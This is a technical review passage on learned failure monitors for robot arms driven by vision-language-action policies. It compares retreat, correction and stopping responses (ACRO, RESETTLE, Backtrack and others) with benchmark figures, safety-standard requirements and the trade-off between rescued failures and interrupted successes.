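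The robot can also discard the rest of its planned actions and get a new plan from the policy. This helps only if the new plan differs from the old one, either because the camera image has changed or because the policy samples its actions at random. The arm in the cube example already replans after 4 of every 16 planned actions, so discarding the plan early would spare it at most three steps. Replanning every few steps can also leave the arm swinging back and forth in front of an obstacle if the policy sometimes passes it on the left and sometimes on the right.

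A correction changes one action and then returns control to the policy. It requires a way to find a better action, such as the critic's gradient in *TAIL-Safe*. A wrong correction of a few millimetres does little harm while the arm moves through open space, but while the gripper is closing on the cube, it can cause the slip that the monitor was meant to prevent.

A retreat moves the arm much farther. It requires a clear path, time for another try, and a policy that may do better the second time. It does the most damage when the arm was holding or pushing something in the right place.

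If a response moves the arm, the designer also has to decide what the gripper does. Suppose a false alarm comes while the robot is carrying a wine glass 20 cm above the table. A routine that opens the gripper before returning home will break the glass. Keeping the gripper closed protects the glass, but if the gripper is holding a fridge handle instead, the retreating arm pulls the door with it. No fixed rule suits both cases, so the routine has to depend on what the gripper is holding.

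Calling a person works only if someone is free to answer and the robot can wait safely until they do. At the tabletop rates in the first section, 100 attempts at cube stacking would produce about 42 alarms, 30 in failing attempts and 12 in good ones. If each attempt lasts 20 seconds, ten robots working without a break would produce about 13 alarms a minute, far too many for one operator. The operator also has to understand the situation before taking over, because someone who doesn't notice the glass in the gripper may do more harm than the policy would have.

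A reset returns the robot and, where possible, the objects to their starting state. The arm can usually move itself back, but the objects need a person, a second policy like the one in *Leave no Trace*, or a device such as a sloped tray that lets parts roll back into place. A reset also throws away all progress. If the red cube is already on the blue one and the gripper only has to let go, a false alarm undoes a nearly finished job.

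Ending the attempt requires only a safe position to stop in. Stopping can't save a failing attempt, so at the same rates it would reduce the successes in 100 attempts from 60 to 48. It still makes sense if further movement could break something, or if starting a new attempt is a better use of the time.

### How ACRO decides when to retreat and where to go

Lee and colleagues designed ACRO around retreats, after which the same VLA continues from a new camera image.

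#### Predicting the time to success

ACRO's critic predicts how soon the policy will finish. Its output is a completion rate λ, which is roughly the chance of finishing at a given future step if the task is still unfinished by then. The rate can differ between seven time bands, such as steps 100 to 200 from now, but is constant within each band. If Λ(h) is the sum of the rates over the next h steps, the chance of success within those steps is

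1 − e^(−Λ(h))

Suppose the rate is 0.002 per step for the next 100 steps and 0.005 for the 100 after that. The sum is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the chance of finishing within 200 steps is about 50%.

The critic learns from recordings of uninterrupted attempts, and some of these end before the robot has finished. For a reading taken d steps before success or the end of the recording, the training loss is

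loss = Λ(d) − δ · ln λ(d)

Here δ is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if the recording ended first. With the rates above, a success after 150 steps gives a loss of 0.45 + 5.30 = 5.75, which training can reduce by raising the rate around step 150. A recording that stops at step 150 without success gives a loss of 0.45, which training can reduce by lowering the rates up to that step. This loss doesn't depend on later rates, because nobody knows what would have happened next.

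Statisticians call such incomplete observations "censored." The loss avoids the truncation bias that Wang and colleagues describe because it doesn't count a timed-out attempt as one that could never have succeeded.

V and Q have separate completion rates. An extra training term pushes Q towards V's value at the next recorded situation, with the time horizon shortened by the steps taken in between. The network is small, with about 440,000 parameters in the kitchen version. Its inputs are the VLA's internal features and the robot's joint state at the last eight readings.

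Preparing the critic took 1,230 recordings for the tabletop and 1,200 for the kitchen, including those for validation and calibration. In a smaller test on three kitchen tasks, ACRO still beat the VLA alone when the critic had learned from only 96 attempts, although the team used another 480 to check the critic and set the threshold.

#### Deciding to interrupt

After training the critic, Lee and colleagues train the logistic regression on the last eight Q-values, using only whether each attempt eventually failed as the label. In principle, the regression can learn to treat a steady decline differently from one bad reading.

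In practice, the regression performed about as well as a plain threshold on Q. On the same three kitchen tasks, it interrupted 96.3% of the attempts that would have failed and 29.1% of those that would have succeeded, compared with 95.7% and 26.3% for the threshold. The critic already summarises the last eight readings internally, which may leave little for the regression to add.

#### Choosing the return point

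ACRO is meant to retreat when the robot has a better chance from an earlier position s′ than from carrying out its present plan a. The difference is

A = V(s′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose the VLA plans to lower an empty gripper onto the blue cube, and Q is 0.2. The arm's three earlier positions had V-values of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.55. Subtracting Q gives 0.30, 0.42 and 0.35, so the arm returns to the second position. Because Q is the same each time, the program can simply pick the position with the highest V.

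This search happens only after an alarm, which saves computing time. Lee and colleagues' published steps don't include a check that the difference is positive, so if Q were 0.2 and the best earlier V were 0.15, the arm would apparently still go back. The team relies on the alarm to make such cases rare.

The program searches further back with each retreat. On the tabletop, it looks back up to 24 steps, then up to 60, then as far as the start of the attempt. In the kitchen, the first two limits are 120 and 300 steps. The arm therefore loses little progress after a small mistake but goes further back if it keeps failing.

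#### Moving back

ACRO moves the arm back along straight segments that stay within 2 cm of positions it has already visited. The arm passed through those positions once without getting stuck, so they are probably still free unless something has moved. Replaying the recorded movements in reverse would be simpler, but it would repeat every detour and hesitation. The gripper keeps its last command throughout the retreat. The program then deletes the old plan, and the VLA starts again from what the cameras show.

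Lee and colleagues compared four return paths on three kitchen tasks, with 450 trials for each path:

| Return path | Success | Average steps per return | Returns that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse replay | 70.7% | 62.0 | 86.2% |
| Simplified replay | 70.9% | 43.4 | 80.5% |
| Straight line | 70.7% | 20.6 | 64.1% |
| ACRO's shortcut | 71.3% | 32.4 | 85.4% |

The shortcut took about half as many steps as reverse replay and reached the target almost as often. But it led to at most three more successes in 450 trials than any other path, a difference that could easily be chance. The trials had generous time limits, so saving 30 steps rarely mattered. The straight line missed its target in over a third of returns without lowering the success rate, which suggests that getting away from the failed position matters more than reaching a particular earlier one.

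#### Re-arming and the cap

After a retreat, the alarm stays off so that it doesn't immediately interrupt the new attempt. It switches back on when two consecutive readings are at least 0.02 above the threshold, or when 16 consecutive readings are below it. Sixteen readings take 64 steps on the tabletop and 160 in the kitchen.

The kitchen version allows up to three retreats per attempt, each at most 200 steps long. The tabletop version has no separate cap, but the steps in every retreat count toward the attempt's 300-step limit. In the kitchen, the robot began a retreat in 284 of 600 trials. It averaged 1.06 retreats per trial over all 600, which works out to about 2.2 per trial in those 284.

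#### Results

These are the success rates without and with ACRO, with retreat steps counted towards the time limit:

| Test | Trials | VLA alone | With ACRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot on plate | 60 | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| Eggplant in basket | 60 | 36.7% | 51.7% |
| Spoon on towel | 60 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Cube stacking | 60 | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| **SimplerEnv, all** | 240 | 49.6% | 60.0% |
| Opening, closing and sliding | 250 | 64.4% | 76.0% |
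| Pick and place | 250 | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Operating controls | 100 | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| **RoboCasa, all** | 600 | 60.7% | 68.0% |
| Real pick and place | 20 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Real cube stacking | 20 | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Real button pressing | 20 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| **Real robot, all** | 60 | 43.3% | 65.0% |

The real robot succeeded in 39 of 60 trials with ACRO and 26 of 60 without it. The gain of 21.7 percentage points is large but imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 39 points if the trials are treated as independent.

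The simulated results are more reliable because they come from more trials. Lee and colleagues also had the kitchen robot retreat on a fixed schedule. It made almost as many retreats per trial, 1.04, but succeeded in only 59.5% of trials, slightly fewer than the VLA alone. The scheduled retreats took twice as many steps in total and went back a fixed distance, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefits of good timing and a good return point. But it agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that retreats at regular intervals saved no time on average.

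An unnecessary retreat can delay the robot only slightly. In 46 kitchen trials, the robot succeeded both with and without ACRO, in both cases after the step at which ACRO first raised an alarm. From that step on, it took an average of 340 steps with ACRO, including the retreats, and 328 without. These averages exclude trials in which a retreat turned a success into a failure.

### Why moving the arm back doesn't restore the scene

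ACRO can reverse the arm's movement, but it doesn't put objects back. In the cube example, the V of 0.62 came from an image in which the red cube was still in its original place. If the cube has since moved ten centimetres, the policy's real chance of success after the retreat could be 0.6 or 0.1. The robot also had more time left when that V was recorded. Lee and colleagues use the recorded V as a stand-in for the real chance because the program doesn't yet have the camera images from after the retreat.

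The kitchen results fit this explanation. ACRO helped considerably with doors, drawers and controls, which stay attached when the arm lets go. In pick-and-place tasks, where the robot can drop or push the object, it added only three successes in 250 trials. Real-world cube stacking is evidence against the explanation, since it had the largest gain of all, but a dropped cube often stays upright and within reach, whereas a bottle may roll off the counter. Trials that record where the objects ended up could settle the question, but the published figures don't separate the results that way.

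Displaced objects are also the main reason to limit retries. Suppose that in 30% of the attempts with an alarm, the cube has fallen off the table and no retry can work. In the other 70%, each retry has a 50% chance. This is how the total would grow:

| Retries allowed | Attempts rescued | Gain from the last retry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35 points |
| 2 | 53% | 18 points |
| 3 | 61% | 9 points |
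| 4 | 66% | 4 points |

After three failed retries, the attempt has a 77% chance of being one of the hopeless ones. A fourth retry would probably waste time, and each failed grasp can also push the cube closer to the edge. These numbers assume retries are independent. A policy that repeats the same bad grasp gains even less from retrying, so Du and colleagues steer later tries away from earlier failures.

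Three retreats of 200 steps each would also use up the whole 600-step limit for the shortest kitchen tasks. When the retries run out, the robot should switch to a stronger response, such as calling a person, because another retreat is unlikely to find the cube.

### Correcting one action at a time

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller response. At each decision, the policy generates two action chunks from the same image with different random numbers. If the two differ by more than a threshold at two decisions in a row, the program intervenes. This alarm doesn't use a critic or preference score.

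The program first discards the planned actions and searches successful demonstrations of the task for the frame most like the current view. It then plans a movement towards the position the robot had in that frame. A second network adjusts this movement to account for differences between the current view and the matching frame, and the program rejects the adjustment if it is too large or points in the wrong direction. The robot executes one corrective action, takes a new image and returns control to the policy.

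The correction takes 83.6 milliseconds to compute. Generating the second chunk added no measurable delay for the two policies that the team timed.

Chen and colleagues ran 10,030 simulated cases from LIBERO-Plus, which changes details such as the camera angle, lighting, object layout and initial arm position. These are the results for three policies:

| Policy | Alone | Movement towards the demonstration only | Full method | Gain with a changed arm position | Gain with a changed layout |
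|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 49.3% | 55.9% | 58.0% | 16.7 points | 5.3 points |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 72.9% | 73.7% | 17.8 points | 1.5 points |
| QwenPI | 80.2% | 83.1% | 84.6% | 21.4 points | 1.0 points |

Just moving towards the demonstrated arm position accounts for between 66% and 78% of each improvement. The method helps most when the arm starts in an unusual place and much less when the objects do. This makes sense because a demonstration shows where the arm should be relative to the objects in that recording, and those objects may now be somewhere else.

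Two policies each ran 20 trials per task on a real Franka arm. Over the three tasks scored as success or failure, QwenPI rose from 46 successes in 60 to 53, and VLAct from 53 to 57. Scores on a longer task with a spoon also rose. ACRO gained more, 13 successes in 60, but the two methods can't be ranked on these numbers because ACRO's policy started from only 26 successes and performed different tasks.

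False alarms do fairly little harm when they trigger only the small correction. With QwenPI, the alarm went off in 9% to 43% of successful attempts, depending on which of seven kinds of change the benchmark had made, but the success rate fell under only one of them, from 98.0% to 97.8%. Resetting after that many false alarms would probably do far more harm. The alarm also went off in 78% to 100% of failed attempts, but many of those failed even with the correction.

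A single action does little to fix some failures. If the policy confidently reaches for the wrong object, its two chunks agree and no alarm sounds. Chen and colleagues also report cases in which the arm stayed in a bad position despite the correction, and they don't claim the method avoids collisions. An arm stuck behind a drawer needs to back out, as it would under ACRO.

### Starting small and escalating

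A robot can also try several responses in order of cost. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, compare each camera image with images from normal attempts and raise an alarm when the closest match is too different. The robot then goes through three steps, moving on only if the image still looks abnormal:

1. It pauses for four to five seconds.
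2. It moves the arm by about 2 cm in a random direction.
3. It returns the arm to a new starting position, chosen at random from a distribution fitted to earlier successful starts, and begins again.

The second step, a small movement, is partly a response to false alarms. The camera image stays the same during a pause, so the detector may repeat its mistake, but moving the robot changes the view slightly. All three steps count towards the time limit, so the robot can't cycle through them forever.

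The team tested the sequence while deliberately causing problems, such as covering the camera. An arm reaching for a door handle succeeded in none of 20 trials without the sequence and in 15 of 20 with it. An arm placing a toy apple in a bowl succeeded in 12 of 25 trials without it and 15 of 25 with it. The door result is convincing, but the apple result is a difference of only three trials. The policy placed the apple in only 14 of 25 trials even when nobody interfered, so the sequence had little to recover.

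| Response | Door handle: times used | Door handle: successes | Bowl: times used | Bowl: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| 2 cm movement | 45 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| New starting position | 42 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

Santhanam and colleagues conclude that restarting works best, but the robot paused before it restarted, which makes the two responses hard to compare. In the bowl test, the experimenters removed each obstruction after five to eight seconds. If the pause lasted four to five seconds there too, it usually ended while the obstruction was still in place. The obstruction may have been gone by the time the robot restarted, so a longer pause might have worked just as well. The team recommends testing each response separately.

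The tasks are also unusually well suited to restarting. The door handle stays attached to the door, and the robot holds the apple from the start, so moving the arm back restores almost everything. If the red cube were on the floor, the third step would return the arm but leave the cube there.

Many of the alarms were detector errors, often triggered by motion blur. The detector also missed some collisions with the door handle, which caused most of the remaining failures in that test. A first response that causes little disruption limits the harm from false alarms, but it doesn't help with missed collisions.

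### A learned monitor beside an emergency stop

A stop that protects people has to meet formal requirements that none of these systems address. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for its arms:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes power.
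- **Category 2** brings the robot to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

A monitor's pause resembles category 2, because the arm stays powered and can continue. Category 2 isn't suitable for shutting a machine down in an emergency, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. In ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, emergency and protective stops have their own safety inputs on the controller and trigger a category 0 or 1 stop. A device such as a presence sensor can trigger a protective stop automatically. Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* describes an emergency stop as the manual action of one individual, so a critic's alarm is not an emergency stop, even if it halts the arm just as quickly.

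The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, makes these functions more explicit. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the first part of the standard now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in the 2011 edition. Emergency and protective stops are both mandatory. IBF Solutions lists a default performance level of c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop, on a reliability scale from a to e (strictest). ACRO's alarm missed 15% of failures in the simulated kitchen, and nobody designed or tested it to detect danger to people, so an engineer couldn't reasonably use it in place of either stop.

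The standard also affects retreats, because its reduced-speed function limits the robot to 250 mm per second. In the kitchen simulation, ACRO allows a retreat to move up to 50 mm per step. On an arm that takes 20 steps a second, that would be 1,000 mm per second, four times the limit. The certified controller has to be able to slow or stop the retreat, whatever the critic predicts.

#### What the European rules require

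The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, applies from 20 January 2027. It exempts machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably covers most of the robots in this section, but it would apply to a commercial product. Several of its requirements bear directly on how an alarm should act:

- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. A retreat must therefore give way to the stop button.
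- No object that the machine is holding may fall or fly out. If a category 0 stop cuts the gripper's power, the gripper needs another way to keep hold of the glass.
- If a stop leaves the power on, the machine has to monitor and maintain the stopped condition. A policy that merely sends no new movements doesn't meet this requirement.
- Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. The program should delete the old plan and wait for a person.

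In automatic mode, a machine may otherwise restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard, so an automatic retry after the monitor pauses the robot could be acceptable. The European Union also treats emergency stops as a backup to other protection, so adding a stop button doesn't make an unsafe retreat acceptable.

Whether the monitor needs certification depends largely on its purpose. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A monitor that only decides when to retry a cube stack doesn't seem to fit this definition. A UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) supports this reading, because it excludes AI used solely for performance, efficiency or convenience. The same monitor does perform a safety function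 if the manufacturer relies on it to keep the arm away from a technician.

In that case, an outside body may have to assess it. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which such an assessment is compulsory, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The Regulation doesn't define this phrase, which could mean only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also those that learned beforehand and no longer change (Intertek, 2025). The critics in this section no longer change after training, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers them.

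The rules are still changing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them.

The UK memorandum also counts an AI system as a safety component if its malfunction could endanger people. This could matter for monitors that move the arm, because a faulty one might trigger a retreat that swings the arm towards someone standing behind it. A faulty monitor that can only request a pause will usually just waste time. A manufacturer can reduce the risk from retreats by sending every movement command through a separate certified controller that limits speed and stops the arm when a person comes close.

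## Weighing stopped failures against interrupted successes

Most unnecessary retreats only delay the robot, but a few ruin an attempt that was going well. A monitor raises the success rate only if its response saves more attempts than it ruins, which depends partly on how often the policy fails without the monitor.

### The change in success rate

Let F be the share of attempts that fail without a monitor and S the share that succeed, so that F + S = 1. With the monitor, a fraction c of the failures turn into successes, and a fraction b of the successes turn into failures. The first change adds cF to the success rate and the second takes away bS:

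change = cF − bS

Suppose the monitor rescues 30% of failures (c) and ruins 7% of successes (b). The cube-stacking policy succeeds 60% of the time, so in 100 attempts the monitor rescues 12 of the 40 failures and ruins 4.2 of the 60 successes, which raises the success rate by 7.8 percentage points. If a better policy succeeds 95% of the time, the monitor rescues 1.5 of the 5 failures and ruins 6.65 of the 95 successes, which lowers the success rate by about 5.2 points.

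The change is positive only if b/c is smaller than F/S, or equivalently, S is below c/(b + c). With these rates, the monitor stops being useful once the policy succeeds in more than 81% of attempts. A team that improves its policy may therefore have to remove a monitor that used to help. In an extreme case from Landeg and Tambe's *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the VLA π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time on a set of simulated tasks. Ruining 1% of those successes would lower the success rate more than rescuing every failure could raise it.

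Both c, the share of failures rescued, and b, the share of good attempts ruined, depend on how the robot responds to an alarm as well as on the monitor. If the monitor catches 75% of failures and a retreat rescues 40% of those, c is 30%. If it raises false alarms in 20% of good attempts and a retreat ruins 35% of those, b is 7%. An engineer can therefore lower b with a gentler response, without changing the critic or its threshold.

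A very accurate critic can also do harm if the response to its warnings is disruptive. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 on software agents built on language models. Acting on its warnings lowered one agent's score on a question-answering benchmark by about 26 points and another's hardly at all. On a simulated household benchmark, a 50-task trial estimated that intervening rescued only 12% of failing runs (c) and broke 56% of succeeding ones (b), so acting on the warnings could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose by up to 2.8 points.

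### The attempts that ACRO gained and lost

The rates of 30% and 7% are close to those that ACRO, the retreat system of Lee and colleagues, had in the simulated kitchen. The VLA alone succeeded in 364 of 600 trials. The table compares each trial with the same trial run without a monitor.

| Trials | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, closing and sliding | 33 of 89 (37%) | 4 of 161 (2%) | +29 |
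| Pick and place | 17 of 90 (19%) | 14 of 160 (9%) | +3 |
| Operating controls | 20 of 57 (35%) | 8 of 43 (19%) | +12 |
| **All, ACRO** | 70 of 236 (30%) | 26 of 364 (7%) | +44 |
| **All, retreats on a fixed schedule** | 50 of 236 (21%) | 57 of 364 (16%) | −7 |

Scheduled retreats saved 50 attempts but lost 57, a net loss of seven that could easily be chance. Counting only the rescues would make the schedule look effective. ACRO's better timing and choice of return point raised rescues to 70 and cut losses to 26, a net gain of 44 that is unlikely to be chance.

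The two smaller gains have different explanations. On tasks that involved operating controls, ACRO ruined nearly a fifth of the successes but still produced a net gain, because the VLA failed more than half the time. In pick and place, ACRO would break even at the observed rates if the VLA succeeded 68% of the time. The VLA already succeeded 64% of the time, so a slightly better policy might have done better without the retreats.

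Some of these changes may not have been due to a retreat. In 45 of the 600 pairs, the first observation differed between the two runs, and in 57 the robot's actions differed before ACRO had changed anything. Such differences should help about as often as they hurt, so they affect the counts of 70 and 26 more than they affect the net gain.

Chance also plays a part, since the same VLA can fail in one run and succeed in the next. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured this by running π0.5 twice on its own in each simulated scene, and once with a learned correction. In a task that involves hitting a block with a hammer, these were the results:

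| | Plain second run | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| First-run failures that succeeded | 43.2% | 63.5% |
| First-run successes that failed | 36.8% | 29.1% |

About two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway. The net gain of 13.5 points is still correct, because a plain second run gains as many attempts as it loses. But much of both c and b is luck, so an engineer shouldn't carry them over to another policy. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time can lose at most about 5% of its successes in a plain second run, compared with 36.8% here. The 5.2-point loss in the earlier example may be too pessimistic if some of the 7% was luck.

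A scripted retreat, which returns the arm to an earlier position after a fixed delay with no learned correction, gained 15.3 points on the hammer task. Sheng and colleagues found no detectable difference between the scripted retreat and the learned correction, and neither helped detectably on the other three tasks. On one of those, placing one object to the left of another, the share of successes that turned into failures was 12.6 percentage points higher with the scripted retreat than with a plain second run. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 24.2 points, so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

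### When the robot simply stops

If an alarm only ends the attempt, c is zero and b equals the false alarm rate. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the damage it prevents or the time it saves outweighs the successes it interrupts.

Suppose the monitor gives a calibrated probability p of failure, meaning that among all the moments it rates at 0.3, 30% lead to failure. Let W be the worth of a success and D the damage that stopping now would avoid. If the robot carries on, the expected result is (1 − p)W − pD. If it stops, the result is zero. Stopping is better when pD is greater than (1 − p)W, which means

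p > W / (W + D)

If a delivery is worth W = 1 and losing the glass a robot is carrying would do four times that much harm, then D = 4 and the robot should stop when p exceeds 0.2. If it is carrying a toy block and a failure does only slight damage, D might be 0.25, which raises the limit to 0.8. At p = 0.3, carrying on is worth −0.5 with the glass and +0.625 with the block, so the robot should stop only if it is carrying the glass.

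D includes only damage that stopping can still prevent. If the glass is already falling, D is close to zero because the alarm comes too late to help. The formula also needs a calibrated probability of failure. A critic that outputs 0.8 when only half of such attempts fail would stop the toy-block robot far too often.

#### Stopping to save time

When a failing robot does no damage, D is mostly the time it would have wasted. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms this saving can offset, assuming that the robot stops, the scene is reset, and a new attempt begins. It counts a reset as 1 and the time of a typical successful attempt as 0.1.

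The simulated policy, a version of OpenVLA, failed 14% of the time, and every failure ran to the 220-step limit. Stopping such an attempt at the first step saves about 0.23 and adds no reset, because a failed attempt needs one anyway. A false alarm adds about 1.24, because it leads to a reset and a new attempt that may itself fail. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from five or six failures stopped at the first step.

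The policy has about six successes for every failure, so even a monitor that caught every failure immediately could afford false alarms in only about 3% of good attempts. The general formula for this limit is

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × (average saving per failure / cost of a false alarm)

where p is now the policy's overall failure rate and the saving counts missed failures as zero. Real monitors have less room. One that measured how long the gripper had been nearly still caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, which reduced the affordable rate to 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%. Using it added 0.08 resets to the cost of each completed task, compared with 0.30 in total for never stopping.

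The weight given to a reset is an assumption, but this monitor still did worse when the team counted a typical attempt as anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. Stopping looked better when the policy was worse. With added noise that made the policy fail 34% of the time, a monitor modelled on *SAFE* lowered the total penalty by about 0.04 in its best test. Nothing could break in these simulations either, so they don't cover cases like the glass.

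### Backtrack

Landeg and Tambe's system, Backtrack, shows that the best threshold depends closely on the response to a detected failure. Backtrack adds a failure detector and a retreat to a VLA without retraining the model. They tested it on SmolVLA, which has 450 million parameters, and on π0-FAST and π0.5, which have about 3.5 billion each.

#### The failure head

The detector, called a failure prediction head, is a small network that takes as input features the VLA has already computed. An attention layer combines the features of all the tokens into one summary, and three more layers turn that summary into a score between 0 and 1. The head adds less than 1% to the VLA's size and runs once per action chunk.

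Its training data are recordings of the VLA working alone, with every frame labeled with the final outcome of its attempt. There were 20,000 attempts for SmolVLA, 7,953 for π0-FAST and 14,000 for π0.5. Only 676 of the π0.5 attempts failed, so Landeg and Tambe sampled frames from failed and successful attempts equally often within each group of tasks.

This balancing helps the head learn from rare failures, but it also means the head's output is not a calibrated probability. If half of the training frames come from failures and only 5.3% of real attempts fail, as with π0.5 on the longest tasks, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a true failure probability of about 33%, and 0.99 to about 85%. This rough conversion ignores the greater length of failed attempts. The difference between score and probability helps explain why thresholds that look extreme work well, and why the score should not be used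 directly in the W/(W + D) rule.

#### The retreat

When the score exceeds the threshold, the program pauses the VLA and replays the arm's recent movements in reverse. It reverses the movements the arm actually made instead of the commands, because an arm that pushed against the table may not have moved as commanded.

On the main benchmark, the gripper's commands also run in reverse, so an arm that retreats past the point where it picked up a glass will release it roughly there. This handles the wine-glass problem better than opening the gripper at once, but the arm returns only approximately, so a glass taken from a narrow shelf could still fall.

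A fixed retreat lasts a set number of steps. An adaptive retreat continues until the failure score drops below a second, lower threshold, subject to a minimum and maximum length. The VLA then takes over again, and the alarm stays off for a cooldown, usually 50 steps, to give the robot time to do something different. The robot can retreat at most three times per attempt, and retreat steps count towards the time limit.

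#### Results for three VLAs

The main tests use LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, with 2,500 attempts for each policy with and without Backtrack.

| Policy | Alone | With Backtrack | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 7.4 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 7.1 (5.9 to 8.3) |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) |

Each total includes runs that the team used to choose the settings. On the held-out runs, the gains were 7.2, 7.4 and 0.7 points, so the result for π0.5 is the least certain.

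All three policies had twice the usual time limit, both with and without Backtrack. The extra time alone raised success rates by 2.3 to 3.7 points, and the gains in the table are in addition to that. On three sets of shorter tasks, where the policies already succeed 85% to 99% of the time, adding Backtrack changed success rates by −0.4 to +5.1 points, and most changes were small.

With c at 30% and b at 7%, a policy as good as π0.5 would have lost about 5 points. π0.5 instead gained 1.6 points because its retreats ruined very few good attempts. The team reports only net changes, but these set an upper limit on b. Even if Backtrack rescued every π0.5 failure, it could have ruined at most 3.9% of the successes and still produced that gain.

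#### Changing the threshold

The team also varied the threshold while keeping the retreat the same. These are the changes in success rate on LIBERO-Long, in points:

| Policy and retreat | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fixed, 50 steps | +0.84 | +0.28 | +1.52 | +1.60 | +0.84 |
| π0.5, adaptive, 50–150 steps | −1.92 | −1.72 | not tested | +0.88 | +0.60 |
| SmolVLA, adaptive, 50–150 steps | +4.76 | +5.44 | +7.40 | +4.60 | +4.00 |
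| π0-FAST, adaptive, 50–150 steps | +0.76 | +3.00 | not tested | +4.40 | +3.60 |
| π0-FAST, adaptive, 25–100 steps | +7.08 | +2.16 | not tested | +5.52 | +4.12 |

At a threshold of 0.90, π0.5 gains 0.84 points with the fixed retreat and loses 1.92 with the adaptive one, and neither 95% interval includes zero. For π0-FAST, 0.90 is the best threshold with the shorter retreat and the worst with the longer one. An engineer who sets the threshold before choosing the response could easily end up with a monitor that makes performance worse. Some of the smaller differences between thresholds, such as the dip at 0.95 for π0.5 with the fixed retreat, are probably noise.

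A test on 2,772 recordings of π0.5, including 135 failures, shows why low thresholds are risky for a good policy. At a threshold of 0.99, the head caught 80% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.0% of the successes. At 0.90, it caught 96% and raised false alarms in 6.1%. The lower threshold catches about 22 more failures and interrupts about 108 more successes. Lowering the threshold helps overall only if a retreat ruins a good attempt less than a fifth as often as it rescues a failing one. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the longer adaptive retreats also use up too much of the time limit when the alarm goes off often, but they did not test this separately.

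All of these results come from simulation. On MetaWorld, a second benchmark, SmolVLA improved with all twelve settings tried, by 2.4 to 5.2 points. Putting the arm back instantly, which is possible only in simulation, gained 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 for driving it back with the same settings. Driving the arm back may therefore eliminate about half of the possible gain, through lost time, an inexact return or contact with objects on the way.

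### The cost of waiting

Each further reading makes it clearer whether an attempt is failing. But waiting leaves less time, and the object may move out of reach, so waiting tends to lower both b and c.

Suppose the red cube slips in 100 attempts, and in 50 of them the policy picks it up again within ten readings and succeeds. The other 50 fail unless the robot retreats. Retreating at once rescues 60% of the failing attempts and ruins 15% of those that would have succeeded, for a net gain of 22.5 successes. Waiting ten readings ruins none, because by then the policy has already picked the cube up in the attempts where it recovers. But in the failing attempts, the arm may have pushed the cube towards the edge of the table during the wait. Waiting is better only if a late retreat still rescues more than 45% of the failing attempts.

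The W/(W + D) rule doesn't consider waiting, because it compares stopping now with never stopping. If the glass can't fall during the next second and the next few readings will probably show whether the attempt will fail, the robot can do better by waiting even when p is above 0.2.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to limit both false alarms and late ones. It predicts what the cameras should show if the planned actions work and compares this with what they do show. Contact, a blocked view or sensor noise can cause a brief mismatch, so the monitor combines several readings before raising an alarm. The arm keeps executing its old plan during this time and while the VLA computes a new one, so the new plan can replace only the actions that are left. In simulated kitchens, replanning on an alarm instead of at regular intervals raised success from 27.6% to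 31.5% with about the same number of plans.

#### The last useful moment

In some tasks, researchers can measure how late a robot can stop and still prevent a failure. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, studied an arm that carries a box on a flat plate at full speed, with only friction holding the box in place. For each recorded drop, they replayed the movement and stopped the arm halfway to the moment of the fall. If the box still fell, they tried an earlier stop, and if it stayed on, a later one. They repeated this to find the last step at which an emergency stop saves the box. They did the same on a real robot, resetting it by hand each time.

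An alarm after that step is useless, however high the detector's confidence. Stopping too early is also a mistake, so the team measured how much of the movement the arm had completed before an alarm. Several versions of an earlier detector caught every failure in simulation, but only because they raised an alarm in every attempt, successful or not, typically after 8% to 27% of the movement.

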